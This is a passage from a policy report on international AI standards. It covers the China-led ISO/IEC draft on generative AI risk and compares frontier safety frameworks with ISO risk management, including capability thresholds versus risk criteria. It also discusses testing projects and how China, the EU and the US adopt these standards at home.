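A clause on risk analysis has sixteen headings for judging the consequences and likelihood of failing each objective, with no text beneath them. The clauses on risk treatment and controls, where a stopping rule would go, contain only titles. These gaps are normal for a new project because ISO requires only an outline with a proposal, so they are not evidence that anyone refused to fill them.

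With the outline, the developer of the pathogen model would have CBRN information on its list of things to consider. Under ISO/IEC 42001 it must assess foreseeable misuse, but a developer that had never tested whether its model provides such information might argue that it had not foreseen the danger. That would be harder to argue if an SC 42 document named the danger. Even so, developers take the outline's objectives into account "depending on the nature of the system", so a developer could still decide that the danger was irrelevant to its model.

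After the assessment, the developer would be in the same position as under ISO/IEC 42001, because the outline does not specify how to measure help with weapons, how much help is too much or what to do about it. The experts could address this in the missing text. Under the heading for the likelihood of a catastrophic threat, for example, they could describe the comparison between people who have the model and people who do not. They could also refer to Singapore's proposed test methods for generative AI, which IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) lists as ISO/IEC 42119-8. The two documents could together reach the third rung if one listed the hazard and the other supplied a test for it.

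A finished text would be guidance, so any threshold in it would only be a recommendation. Buyers, insurers or courts might still treat it as the normal standard of care.

### From ballot to committee draft

The ballot on the project opened at the end of October 2024 and closed on 22 January 2025. The form is dated 29 October, while Genorma (2024), a catalogue of standards, gives 30 October. DIN, the German national body, dates the start of the project to 12 February 2025, but ISS (2025), the Serbian national body, dates its entry into the working draft stage to 21 July 2025. Either drafting started late or the stage was registered after drafting had begun.

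According to ISS (2026), the committee draft went out to members on 8 May 2026, two weeks after SC 42's plenary in Singapore. ISO (2026) lists the draft among those it registered that month.

| Step | Date planned in the 2024 form | Actual date |
|---|---|---|
| First working draft | 20 January 2025 | Not public |
| Committee draft | 20 August 2025 | 8 May 2026 |
| Text ready for the next vote | 20 July 2026 | None on record |
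| Publication | 20 January 2027 | Pending |

The committee draft was more than eight months late. If the rest of the schedule slips by as much, ISO and IEC will publish the specification in the autumn of 2027.

The project needed a two-thirds majority to start, so many countries besides China and its close partners must have voted for it. They accepted a proposal that gave the risk of AI helping people gain CBRN knowledge as one reason for the work. No published record shows how individual countries voted, including whether the United States or Britain was in favour.

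European bodies have since followed the project. BSI, the British national body, put the proposal out for public comment, and its project page lists a number for a planned British edition. DIN has assigned the project to its own committee on trustworthiness. These steps don't amount to support for the text, since national bodies often track projects they want to change.

The latest stage on record is the committee draft of May 2026. The usual comment period would have ended between early July and late August, but ISO's catalogue entry lists no result. SC 42 can now revise the draft and circulate it again, or put it to a vote for publication.

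### China's claim to be first

On 24 November 2026, China's market regulator called the project the world's first proposal for an international standard on generative AI governance. Xinhua's *我国牵头推动全球首个生成式人工智能治理国际标准提案* (2026) gives a full Chinese title that matches that of TS 25568 and reports that China drafted it jointly with several other countries.

Whether the claim holds depends on the word "governance". SC 42 was already working on generative AI when SAC filled in its form, which cites the committee's generative AI amendment as an approved project. But that amendment deals with terms and concepts rather than governance. The ballot on India's proposal on the quality of generative AI output opened on 11 November 2024, according to Genorma's *Guidance for output data quality of generative AI applications* (2024), twelve days after the Chinese one.

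The regulator's claim is therefore defensible within ISO and IEC. It is less secure if other organisations' documents also count as international standards, because the World Digital Technology Academy, which is not part of the ISO system, published a generative AI standard in 2024.

Singapore's government agencies also described their testing proposal as a first in the world, according to W.Media's *Singapore proposes new AI testing standard* (2026). Both countries' claims can be true because each defined its category narrowly. Being first matters less than the regulator's announcement suggests. An early proposal lets a country supply the project leader and write the first draft, but the other members can rewrite that draft.

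### What may have changed since 2024

It is not publicly known whether the text still includes the objective on catastrophic threats. Committee drafts go to members, and the public scope, unchanged since 2024, mentions "objectives" without listing them.

The regulator's announcement, the only other clue, gave deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models as examples of the common global risks that the project addresses, and left out CBRN knowledge and loss of control. The omission is weak evidence that the draft has dropped the objective and moved towards more familiar harms. Officials at a press conference naturally choose examples that the public knows, and both examples fit the 2024 outline, which covers fabricated images of people and corrupted training data.

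The working group could drop the objective without a vote. When countries comment on a committee draft, the group's experts settle the comments by consensus, and deleting a disputed line is often the quickest way to agree. American delegates might object to anything that looks like a burden on developers. Other members might think weapons are a matter for governments, or that "catastrophic" is too strong a word for a list that includes obscene content. Comments can also add to the draft, for example if a country with a safety institute asks for a test under a heading the outline left empty.

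Even a complete text would be only one example of severe risks entering SC 42 through a Chinese proposal, and the 2024 ballot already largely shows that this is possible. It would not show that rival countries would accept a limit on what a model may do, because the outline did not propose one. The proposal also reveals little about the Chinese government's priorities. SAC submitted it, but the project leader works for a company, other countries' experts handled the outline, and China's other SC 42 projects are mostly about data, computing and performance.

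Comparing the 2024 outline with the published specification would be more informative. If the specification kept the CBRN line and added a test for it, the members would have agreed on more than how an organisation should run itself. If the line was removed, the reason would matter, but it would be in the comments that countries submit on drafts, which are not public.

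## Standards compared with developers' frontier safety frameworks

No SC 42 text limits what a model may do, but several AI companies have set their own limits in frontier safety frameworks. These policies require safeguards or a halt when a model has dangerous capabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI issued the first ones in late 2023, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) counts twelve companies that published frameworks after the Seoul summit of May 2024.

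Developers' frontier safety frameworks are the obvious source for an international norm on severe risks. How much SC 42 could use from them depends partly on how well they fit existing standards.

### The Oxford comparison

In October 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which are among the longest established, with ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894. It also draws on ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises standards writers on safety, and ISO 14971, the risk standard for medical devices. It sets aside ISO/IEC 42001 because that standard covers an organisation's overall management, of which risk management is only one part.

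The comparison covers six elements of risk management.

| Element | Strong in the standards, often missing from the frameworks | Strong in the frameworks, rare in the standards |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management system | Separate roles for managers and overseers, enough resources, continual improvement | Reports of serious incidents, testing by outsiders |
| Risk criteria | Criteria based on consequences and likelihood, with reasons | Thresholds for particular dangers, such as cyberattacks |
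| Risk identification | A broad search for risks, including the limits of what is known | A ready list of catastrophic risks |
| Risk analysis | Several techniques, and an estimate of how large the risk is | Tests of the model, with warning signs that trigger deeper tests |
| Risk evaluation | A documented comparison before and after safeguards | Fixed outcomes, such as stopping development |
| Risk treatment | A justified plan, and a decision about the risk that remains | Specific safeguards, such as misuse filters and staged release |

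The word "evaluation" causes confusion because AI developers use it for testing a model, which ISO would call part of risk analysis. In ISO's vocabulary, risk evaluation comes afterwards, when the organisation compares the results with its risk criteria and decides whether to act.

ISO 31000 describes how to search for risks but does not name any. The developers' frameworks mostly start from a list, so a company will at least consider the risk from pathogens, but a list can leave risks out. OpenAI includes a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Meta's conditions are similar but do not require that the risk be measurable. A severe risk that nobody knows how to measure could therefore stay off OpenAI's list, while a developer following ISO 31000 should record it and note what is not known about it.

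The frameworks are more practical than the standards about when to test. Anthropic makes an initial assessment and carries out a fuller one where appropriate, and Microsoft looks for early signs of a dangerous capability before it tests in depth. General risk standards rarely describe such triggers. But the medical device standard is stricter about reusing old results. A manufacturer that relies on the analysis of a similar device must systematically examine how the differences could create hazards. If an AI developer skipped its full biology tests because a new model performed much like the last one on general benchmarks, this rule would also require it to check whether any difference, such as a new set of biology papers in the training data, could create a hazard.

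Guide 51 puts safe design first among safeguards, followed by guards and then information for the user. For the pathogen model, this would mean trying to build it without the dangerous knowledge before relying on a filter, and relying on a filter before relying on a warning. The developers' frameworks contain many AI-specific measures but rarely explain how the company will carry them out. OpenAI's is an exception, with a plan for choosing safeguards and establishing that they are sufficient.

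Companies also assign responsibility in different ways. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer decides with the chief executive whether some measures are sufficient, and shares plans with the board and a trust. OpenAI has an internal advisory group and a board committee that provides oversight. The standards stress giving the people in these roles enough staff and money, but most of the frameworks do not clearly commit companies to doing so.

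Ziosi and colleagues worked from published documents, so they may have missed what companies do in private. All five companies they studied are American, so the paper can show what ISO standards would add to American practice but not whether Chinese developers would accept similar thresholds. The five are not fully typical even of Western companies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the research organisation METR, found that xAI and Magic relied heavily on numerical benchmarks, unlike most others, and that NVIDIA and Cohere emphasised risks in particular fields of use.

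### Putting ISO/IEC 42001 back in

A comparison that leaves out ISO/IEC 42001 makes the standards look weaker in a few areas than they are. That standard requires an organisation to provide resources, and its annex has controls on informing users about incidents and letting staff report concerns. ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 do not explicitly cover incident reporting.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a developer to have risk criteria but supplies none, and a frontier safety framework consists largely of such criteria. A developer could therefore write its framework into its management system. An outside auditor could then check whether the developer had kept to its own thresholds, and a release that broke them would be a nonconformity. This would also give the standard some content on severe risks.

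ISO/IEC 42001 does not require a developer to do this, and a developer that did could still loosen its thresholds later if it documented the change. The arrangement would help most with a company that intends to keep its promises but might neglect them under pressure.

### A threshold and a risk criterion

The frameworks and ISO 31000 differ most in how they define "too dangerous". OpenAI's 2025 framework has two tiers of model capability, "high" and "critical". In biology, a model reaches "high" if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI must then have sufficient safeguards before it releases the model.

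ISO 31000 has no thresholds of its own. An organisation that follows it decides how to measure consequences and likelihood and how to combine them into a level of risk. A developer might set a criterion for the severity and likelihood of real-world harm, such as "The added chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people or more shall stay below 1 in 1,000 per year."

The two can give different answers about the same model. In the invented example below, Model X gives each novice a lot of help and Model Y gives much less, but Model Y is free to download, so many more people try to misuse it. For small probabilities, the yearly risk is roughly the number of attempts that year multiplied by the added chance that each succeeds.

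| | Added chance per attempt | Attempts per year | Added chance of an attack per year | Over the capability threshold? | Over the risk criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 1 in 10,000 | 50 | 1 in 200 | Yes | Yes |
| Model X, with safeguards that remove 90% of the help | 1 in 100,000 | 50 | 1 in 2,000 | Yes | No |
| Model Y | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | No | Yes |

Model Y is the most dangerous of the three because it is widely used, but a capability threshold based on how much a model helps an individual user does not catch it. The risk criterion also shows that Model X's safeguards are sufficient, because they reduce its risk from five times the limit to half the limit. The capability threshold shows only that Model X needs safeguards.

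The criterion's weakness is that it depends on numbers nobody knows. No one has a reliable count of the people who would try to make a pathogen with a chatbot, or a record of successes from which to estimate their chances. An estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred, and a developer eager to release a model could choose assumptions that give the answer it wants. A capability threshold, by contrast, requires only a test of the model, which an outsider can repeat.

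The aviation industry accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, a criterion engineers can work with because they know how often parts fail. Developers of frontier models, by contrast, have to prepare for abilities that no model has yet shown, as the Frontier Model Forum points out.

Ziosi and colleagues ask developers to justify each capability threshold and link it explicitly to severity and likelihood, rather than to drop thresholds. They found that the frameworks usually leave this link implicit, and that it is unclear whether the same tier means the same amount of risk in different fields. Without the link, a reader cannot tell whether a company is stricter about one danger than another.

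The added risk in the table is known as marginal risk, the risk a model poses beyond what people could do without it. In a letter to NIST, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) recommended comparing a model with existing alternatives, including tools that do not use AI. This is sensible for one model at a time, but if the alternatives include rival models, each new release adds little to a danger that all the developers have created together. An international standard could set a common baseline for all developers, which no single company can do.

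### Projects meant to close the gap

Three projects could bring some of this content into formal standards. Two are in SC 42, and the third belongs to INCITS, an American standards developer that ANSI accredits. (The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also draws on both traditions, but it is not an ISO or IEC document.)

| | INCITS 594202x | Preliminary item on AI safety | ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 |
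|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Managing the risks unique to frontier AI | Safety of AI models, systems and applications | Testing of generative AI that takes and produces text |
| Venue | INCITS | SC 42 | SC 42, with the software engineering subcommittee SC 7 |
| Proposer | Not public | Not public | Singapore |
| Latest known stage | Call for participants, June 2026 | Preliminary work item, May 2026 | Approved project, June 2026 |
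| Known participants | Frontier Model Forum | James Gealy of SaferAI (leader) | Gealy (editor), MLCommons |
| Chinese experts | None on record | None on record | None on record, but China probably has experts in the group |

#### The American project

INCITS 594202x, *Information Technology—Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI*, is for the most advanced general-purpose systems. It gives advanced biological and cybersecurity threats as examples of what these systems could create, according to ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). INCITS wants it to cover all of risk management, from finding risks to treating them, which would take it at least to the hazard rung of the ladder. But its title calls it a framework, and it could turn out to be a better process with frontier examples and no tests or thresholds.

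Chris Meserole, executive director of the developers' association, endorsed the standard in the announcement and was to moderate a session on the subject at ANSI's summit in Denver in July 2026, with speakers from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley. INCITS invited companies, government, academics and civil society to join. ANSI's announcement names no Chinese participants but does not bar them.

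ANSI has not announced a plan to send INCITS 594202x to SC 42, though doing so would be fairly easy. INCITS's AI committee also prepares the American position on SC 42's work, and the process that replaced the fast track would let the United States propose a finished American standard as an international one. The closest thing to a stated intention concerns a different document. In September 2025 the Frontier Model Forum urged NIST to feed its draft standard on testing AI into SC 42, with separate guidance for advanced general-purpose models. The industry group therefore supports taking American texts to SC 42 in principle, but INCITS 594202x is a domestic project for now.

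#### The preliminary item on safety

In May 2026, James Gealy was leading a new SC 42 preliminary work item on the "Safety of AI models, systems and applications", according to Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026). Gealy is the second author of the Oxford comparison and works for SaferAI, a French non-profit that models AI risks. He spent fifteen years as an engineer testing and operating spacecraft at Northrop Grumman and Airbus.

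The title is broad, and the word "models" may be important. ISO/IEC 42001 applies to organisations, and the China-led draft on generative AI covers systems, meaning the products people use. Many severe risks arise in the model itself, before anyone builds a product around it. The Frontier Model Forum also asked for separate treatment of models and systems, because developers often add safeguards only to the system, and those safeguards are lost if someone takes the model out.

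The title gives little information, though, and a preliminary item has no agreed text. It will advance only if someone turns it into a formal proposal. Gealy is the only person publicly known to be working on it. Chinese experts could join, since China has experts in all five of SC 42's working groups.

#### Benchmarks and red teaming

ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 is further along. It will combine requirements and guidance for testing generative AI through benchmarking, which scores a system against set criteria, and red teaming. According to EnterpriseSG, it builds on Singapore's testing tools. A companion project, ISO/IEC TS 42119-7, gives guidance on red teaming for all kinds of AI (ISS's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7* describes its scope).

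The ballot on Singapore's proposal had closed by 10 June 2025, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, and the project started on 12 September 2025, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8*. ISO still listed it as newly registered in June 2026, two months after SC 42 discussed it at its plenary in Singapore. MLCommons is contributing its experience with safety benchmarks. After SC 42's plenary in Sydney, it reported that two earlier parts of the same series already cited its benchmarks as examples.

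BSI's proposal *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, which indicates the likely scope of the eventual text, treats safety as a part of quality. It names invented answers, toxic content, misinformation, bias and leaks of sensitive data as risks, but no weapons risks. The project covers attacks through prompts but excludes methods such as corrupting the training data. It will describe what a good assessment should cover but will not set numerical requirements, such as a minimum number of prompts.

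A developer could apply these methods to biology but would get only part of the answer. Red teaming can show that a determined user can get the model to explain a dangerous step. The experiment with the pathogen model tested whether untrained people got further with the model than without it, which requires a controlled comparison between groups of people. The proposal does not describe one. The finished specification could usefully make tests of refusals and safeguards more comparable between countries without becoming a frontier-risk norm.

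Chinese experts are probably taking part in the work on 42119-8, though no public document names any. A joint group is writing the text, and SESEC reported in December 2025 that Chinese experts took part in six of SC 42's joint groups.

Safety institutes already influence the project from outside. Singapore's proposal cites two joint testing exercises by the institutes' network, a Japanese guide to red teaming, and Inspect, the British institute's testing software. Methods that the institutes develop can therefore reach countries outside their network, including China, if a member brings them into the project.

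### Should SC 42 write frontier-risk norms?

The case for SC 42 is that China, the United States and the European countries all have a vote there, and that national bodies in many countries already publish its texts. Similarly, the Frontier Model Forum told NIST that advanced models are used around the world, so their testing needs global standards consistent with the existing ISO/IEC ones. The case against SC 42 is that it is slow, its membership is broad, weapons research requires secrecy, and there are too few experts.

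The China-led draft on generative AI took about two years to go from proposal to committee draft, and ISO normally reviews a published standard only every five years. A company can revise its framework whenever its management agrees. If a standard specified which biology questions developers must ask a model, the questions could be obsolete before SC 42 published them.

Some parts of a norm go out of date more slowly than others. Aviation's limit on catastrophic failures goes back to American guidance from 1988 and does not depend on any particular aircraft. A criterion based on the number and likelihood of deaths would also outlast many generations of AI models. SC 42 could define terms such as marginal risk, require every developer to set and justify a threshold for help with biological weapons, and leave the tests to safety institutes or industry groups, which could update them without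 a new ballot. The drawback is that SC 42 would be left with the part most like a process norm, though the duty to set and justify a threshold would still go beyond anything in ISO/IEC 42001.

Agreement is a harder problem than speed. Singapore expected more than 35 national bodies at the plenary, and the easiest text for them all to accept is a vague one. However, an SC 42 Technical Specification needs the support of only two-thirds of the P-members voting. At least that share backed the work on generative AI, whose proposal listed chemical and biological dangers. This is fair evidence that members will agree to name a severe hazard. There is no such evidence that they will agree to limits, and the racing game gives reason to expect much more resistance to them.

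Who writes the first draft may also matter. If the United States finished INCITS 594202x and then offered it to SC 42, other members would vote on a text that American institutions had largely shaped, through a process that favours documents they can accept unchanged. A project with Chinese and American co-editors from the start, like the one on performance measurement, would probably have a better chance of being accepted, although it would take longer.

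The need for secrecy limits what such a project could contain. A good test of whether a model helps with biological weapons concentrates on the steps that are hardest for an attacker, so a detailed description of the test is also a guide to those steps. SC 42's drafts go to all its members, and anyone can buy the finished standard. American export rules add a legal barrier, since the exemption for standards work covers only lightly controlled technology.

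A standard for testing dangerous capabilities could require harmless stand-in tasks, a comparison group without the model and a review by qualified biologists, while each laboratory kept its own tasks secret. The Frontier Model Forum has already published reports on how developers assess these capabilities, including tests of bottlenecks and simulated threats, so the method can be discussed openly. However, results would be hard to compare. If a Chinese laboratory's model passed and an American laboratory's model failed, the cause might be the models or the difficulty of the hidden tasks. Laboratories could reduce this uncertainty by also running a shared set of harmless tasks.

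Experts are in short supply. For biological risks, the Frontier Model Forum recommends involving microbiologists, virologists and biochemists with advanced degrees and laboratory experience. SC 42 consists mostly of people who know software and management systems, and it has no formal link with ISO's biotechnology committee. Gealy's workload is another sign that few people do this work. Besides editing 42119-8 and leading the preliminary item, he co-edits the European standard on AI risk management, according to Z/Yen.

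SC 42 has dealt with similar gaps by setting up joint groups, for example on health and functional safety. It could do the same with the biotechnology committee, and national bodies could appoint staff from safety institutes. Neither step requires a rule change. But the biologists who can judge these tests are also in demand at the AI companies and the institutes. The committee could probably find enough of them to review a test method, which is a smaller job than writing and maintaining the tests.

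### Faster venues

Other groups can move faster because they include fewer parties. In October 2026 the White House and some of the leading AI companies released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as a voluntary document that sets out a path towards self-regulation of frontier AI. Such an agreement could change what American developers do sooner than any ISO project could, but China's government has no vote in it and so has little reason to follow it.

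An earlier attempt did include both American and Chinese companies. In 2024 the World Digital Technology Academy, a non-profit outside the ISO system, released two documents in Geneva on testing the security of generative AI applications and of large language models. Researchers from Nvidia, Meta and other companies wrote the first, and its reviewers included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the Chinese companies Ant, Baidu and Tencent. Ant employees wrote the second, according to Feng's *China's Ant, Baidu, Tencent collaborate with US firms OpenAI, Nvidia*. Staff at American and Chinese companies can evidently agree on testing methods without a committee of national bodies, at least for ordinary security.

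The academy's two documents appear to have had little influence on SC 42. Singapore's proposal for 42119-8, which went to a ballot about a year later, covers similar topics. It cites more than a dozen ISO and IEC documents and the safety institutes' work, but neither of the academy's documents. BSI's copy of the proposal describes the existing testing methods as fragmented. Companies may still use the academy's methods internally, but no national standards body had voted on them, so no member had a reason to defend them when SC 42 took up the subject.

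## How China, the European Union and the United States use the standards at home

National standards bodies vote on SC 42's texts, then decide whether to publish them in their own countries. Governments decide separately whether to refer to them in law.

ISO and IEC recognise two kinds of national adoption. An identical adoption keeps the technical content of the international text, though the national body may translate it. A modified adoption changes the technical content, and the national body must declare and explain each change. A national standard that only uses ideas from an international one does not count as an adoption.

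China, the European standards bodies and the United States have all adopted ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard for AI. But for the AI systems that worry them most, Chinese and European authorities rely on their own texts, and American states set requirements in law.

### China: one adoption and two rewrites

The prefix on a Chinese national standard shows whether it is mandatory (GB), recommended (GB/T) or a guidance document (GB/Z). Regulators may still judge companies by a recommended standard.

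China's edition of ISO/IEC 42001 is GB/T 45081-2024, which SAMR, the market regulator, issued on 28 November 2024. Its title page names ISO/IEC 42001:2023, and the text is most likely an unchanged translation. China's digital standards library dates the plan for the standard to 30 December 2022, a year before ISO and IEC published the international text. Like the international text, GB/T 45081 lets each developer set its own limits on risk.

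Chinese drafters have also drawn on ISO/IEC 42001 for their own standards. An association standard from January 2025 referred to its frameworks, and a national project on the maturity of companies' use of AI now builds on the association standard, according to SESEC. Huawei and Alibaba Cloud are among the leading drafters. The project grades companies on strategy, resources, application, management and efficiency, so it measures how thoroughly a company has adopted AI more than how safely it uses AI.

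China treated ISO/IEC 23894, the guidance on AI risk, differently. In October 2025 it published GB/T 46347-2025, on assessing how well an organisation manages AI risk. The standard takes its description of the risk management process from ISO/IEC 23894, but SESEC calls it "neither an adoption nor a modification". It has its own model for assessing risk, with graded risk levels, a list of risk elements and requirements for an organisation's capabilities. It also gives a quantitative method for working out a product's risk level.

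Organisations that follow ISO/IEC 23894 choose their own criteria, so they can rate the same chatbot differently. GB/T 46347 is more specific than its source because it sets a common grading method. This should bring ratings closer together, and an outside assessor could check the arithmetic. However, a scale for products in general need not cover biological weapons. GB/T 46347 is also a recommended standard, so companies may ignore it unless a regulator or a customer asks for it.

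#### A national version of the generative AI guidance

The clearest case of rewriting is ISO/IEC TS 25568, the China-led draft on the risks of generative AI. In December 2025 China's mirror committee discussed a proposal for a national standard on the same subject. The proposal's main drafters, from Alibaba Cloud, also contribute to the international text, and they based the national draft on its framework.

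When members asked whether China would adopt the international standard, an Alibaba Cloud expert answered that the framework would carry over but the technical specifications were unlikely to be directly applicable in China. The drafters expected the changes to be too large for even a modified adoption. Most Chinese experts welcomed the proposal, and many wanted to publish it before the ISO/IEC specification, partly to gain a first-mover advantage.

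SESEC's account doesn't list the planned changes, but Chinese law suggests one likely reason for them. The government's Interim Measures for generative AI require services to uphold core socialist values. SC 42 could hardly include that requirement in a standard for forty countries, and a national standard without it would be of little use to a Chinese provider preparing for a government assessment.

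A year later Jia Yijun, an expert from the institute that runs the mirror committee, described the international text more favourably. He told People's Daily's *中国牵头的AI标准，海外用起来了吗？* (2026) that Chinese model companies could refer to it directly in product development, content review, model evaluation and compliance work. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a company may find general guidance useful and still need a separate text for Chinese law. But the Alibaba Cloud expert's remark is the better guide to the role the international text will have in China, because that expert was explaining a drafting decision to colleagues, while Jia was speaking to a newspaper about a Chinese achievement.

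If the country that leads a standard plans to change it substantially before using it at home, publication by ISO and IEC will not by itself give China and other countries the same rules. They would share a list of risks and a vocabulary, but each would choose its own measures.

### China's cybersecurity committee

Safety rules for Chinese chatbots come mainly from TC260, the national technical committee on cybersecurity, rather than from the mirror committee. TC260 rarely adopts or converts international standards, according to SESEC's *China's AI Policies, Regulations and Standards as of 2025* (2025).

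TC260's documents matter because of the Interim Measures, which took effect in August 2023. The measures require providers to register their models and pass a security assessment before releasing public generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. They exempt internal research and services that are not open to the public. In 2024, TC260 wrote a technical document on basic security requirements to support the measures. It then extended the document into a recommended national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025.

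| Document | Date | Force | Severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB 45438-2025, labelling AI-generated content | In effect September 2025 | Mandatory | None |
| GB/T 45654-2025, security requirements for generative AI services | In effect November 2025 | Recommended, but supports a compulsory assessment | Few; most of its 31 risk categories concern content and users' rights |
| Emergency response guidelines for generative AI | September 2025 | Guidance | AI-generated cyberattacks |
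| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | 15 September 2025 | Guidance | Biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons; loss of human control |
| Ethics-Safety Guidelines for AI Applications 1.0 | May 2026 | Guidance | Human control over applications, but no stated weapons content |

GB/T 45654 covers content safety, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and the reliability of services. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), it sets out tests and numerical thresholds that a provider should meet before release. It therefore ranks higher than any SC 42 management standard on the ladder from process to response, though mostly for hazards such as banned content. Chinese regulators evidently don't object to numerical limits on what a model may do, but they have so far applied them to content and service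 risks, which they already police.

The AI Safety Governance Framework is the TC260 document that comes closest to addressing frontier risk. TC260 wrote it with China's national computer emergency response centre and published version 1.0 in September 2024. Version 2.0 adds "prevent loss of control" to its principles, acknowledges that people could misuse open-source models, and calls for agreement on a joint response to loss of control. It also grades risks by application scenario, scale of use and the model's level of intelligence. But the framework is non-binding and sets only general strategy, so a developer with the pathogen model from the earlier example would find the hazard mentioned but no specific level of risk at which to stop.

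The guideline of May 2026 deals with more everyday concerns. Alibaba, Huawei, DeepSeek, Tsinghua University and others drafted it, according to the World Internet Conference (2026), a Beijing-based organisation co-founded by Alibaba, Tencent and others. It calls for human control, emergency response and intervention at key stages of an application, and warns users against emotional dependence on AI. The conference's summary lists job losses, responsibility for decisions and energy use among its concerns, but not weapons or other catastrophic misuse.

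The Chinese documents with the most practical force deal least with severe risks, and the document that names the worst risks is guidance. Zhang and colleagues similarly find that Chinese regulation as a whole focuses mainly on harmful content and security. They want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks and to make leading developers maintain frontier safety policies. They argue that these requirements would fit China's emergency management system, which already separates prevention and monitoring from response and recovery. The national emergency plan of February 2025 listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases.

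China already has a model for such policies, but it is voluntary. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a risk management framework for frontier AI with two kinds of threshold. A "yellow line" is an early warning that calls for more protection and oversight. A "red line" marks an unacceptable risk and can lead to limits on development or release. The red lines include lowering the barriers to acquiring harmful biological agents, and the framework names benchmarks for testing this. These thresholds are much like those of American developers, and Chinese experts wrote them without waiting for SC 42.

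### Chinese standards abroad

China is also taking its national standards directly to other countries. SAMR began by publishing foreign-language versions of 15 AI standards, including some in Khmer and Lao, and plans to translate 78 into 12 languages, according to People's Daily. (These are different from the 78 international standards that China counts as its own.) China has also started joint standards projects with Laos and Cambodia and set up a working group with Russia that is studying how to test the abilities of large models.

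These agreements give other governments access to translated Chinese standards without a vote by SC 42's members. The agreements could become a rival route to shared rules, especially in countries with few standards experts of their own. But governments are not required to use the translations, and the article gives no example of a foreign regulator applying one.

### Why the European Union wrote its own

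The EU's AI Act (2024) places detailed duties on providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Much of the technical detail is meant to come from harmonised standards. The process has several steps:

1. The European Commission sends a request to the European standards organisations.
2. Experts in JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, draft the standard, while Commission officials attend as observers.
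3. The Commission checks the finished text against the law.
4. If the text passes, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

A provider that follows a cited standard gets a presumption of conformity. The authorities must then show that the provider has broken the law, instead of the provider having to show that it has complied. This is a strong incentive to follow the standard, but a European standard gives no such protection until the Commission has cited it (step 4).

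The European Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight and quality management. European standards writers prefer international texts where they can use them. But the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match those of the quality management system that the AI Act requires, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, so the Commission requested a new standard.

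ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU's AI Act ask different things of a company that provides software for screening job applicants. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the provider sets its own risk criteria and manages the system to meet its own objectives. Article 17 of the AI Act requires a quality management system that ensures compliance with the Act, including procedures for testing, monitoring the product after sale and reporting serious incidents to the authorities. A provider could therefore have an excellent management system by ISO's criteria while accepting, and fully documenting, a risk of unfair rejections that the Act doesn't allow.

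The same problem is worse for risk management. The AI Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, while ISO/IEC 23894 keeps the broader ISO 31000 definition. The Act's risk management rules protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, so a provider cannot treat an applicant's rights as one objective among several. ISO/IEC 23894 is also only guidance, so it contains no requirements for an auditor to check. JTC 21 is therefore writing its own risk management standard as well.

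The new quality management standard, EN 18286, covers governance, control over a system's life cycle and documentation. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as the first standard to support the AI Act. Adam Leon Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, calls it "home-grown" rather than a text that CEN and ISO develop together.

#### What Europe did take over

Europe has adopted ISO/IEC 42001 even though JTC 21 decided to write new texts. CEN approved it as a European standard on 13 March 2026 "without any modification". CEN's 34 member countries, which include non-EU states such as Britain, Switzerland, Norway, Serbia and Türkiye, had to publish or endorse it by September 2026 and withdraw any conflicting national standard. CEN's rules thus put an identical text into 34 countries through one decision, which no other region's standards bodies can match.

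Europe has also adopted ISO/IEC 23894 and the vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989. The generative AI amendment to the vocabulary went to ISO and CEN members in parallel so that both bodies could publish the same text.

A European company can use two European standards on managing AI. EN ISO/IEC 42001 helps it organise its work and show customers a certificate, while EN 18286 helps it comply with the EU AI Act. The two overlap, so a company that meets the first has probably done part of the work for the second, but only EN 18286 brings a presumption of conformity with the Act.

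SC 42's best chance of getting a text into EU law is on logging. SC 42 and JTC 21 have been developing ISO/IEC 24970 jointly, and Smith reported that it had reached consensus shortly before its ballot. Logging is on the Commission's list, and there is little political disagreement about keeping a record of what a system did. If the Commission cited the standard, a text on which China and the United States both had a vote would help decide whether companies comply with EU law.

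#### The claim about data quality

On 24 November 2026 Fan Kefeng, vice-president of the institute that runs China's mirror committee, said that "relevant EU bodies" had adopted ISO/IEC 5259-4 as an important technical reference for assessing whether AI complies with the rules, as 付 reported. China led the development of this standard, which covers processes for data quality. Two days later Yicai's *中国牵头制定！这一国际标准成30余个欧洲国家重要技术参考* (2026) reported a broader claim from China's National Data Administration, that the standard had become a reference in more than 30 European countries.

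"Adopted" could mean any of three things here:

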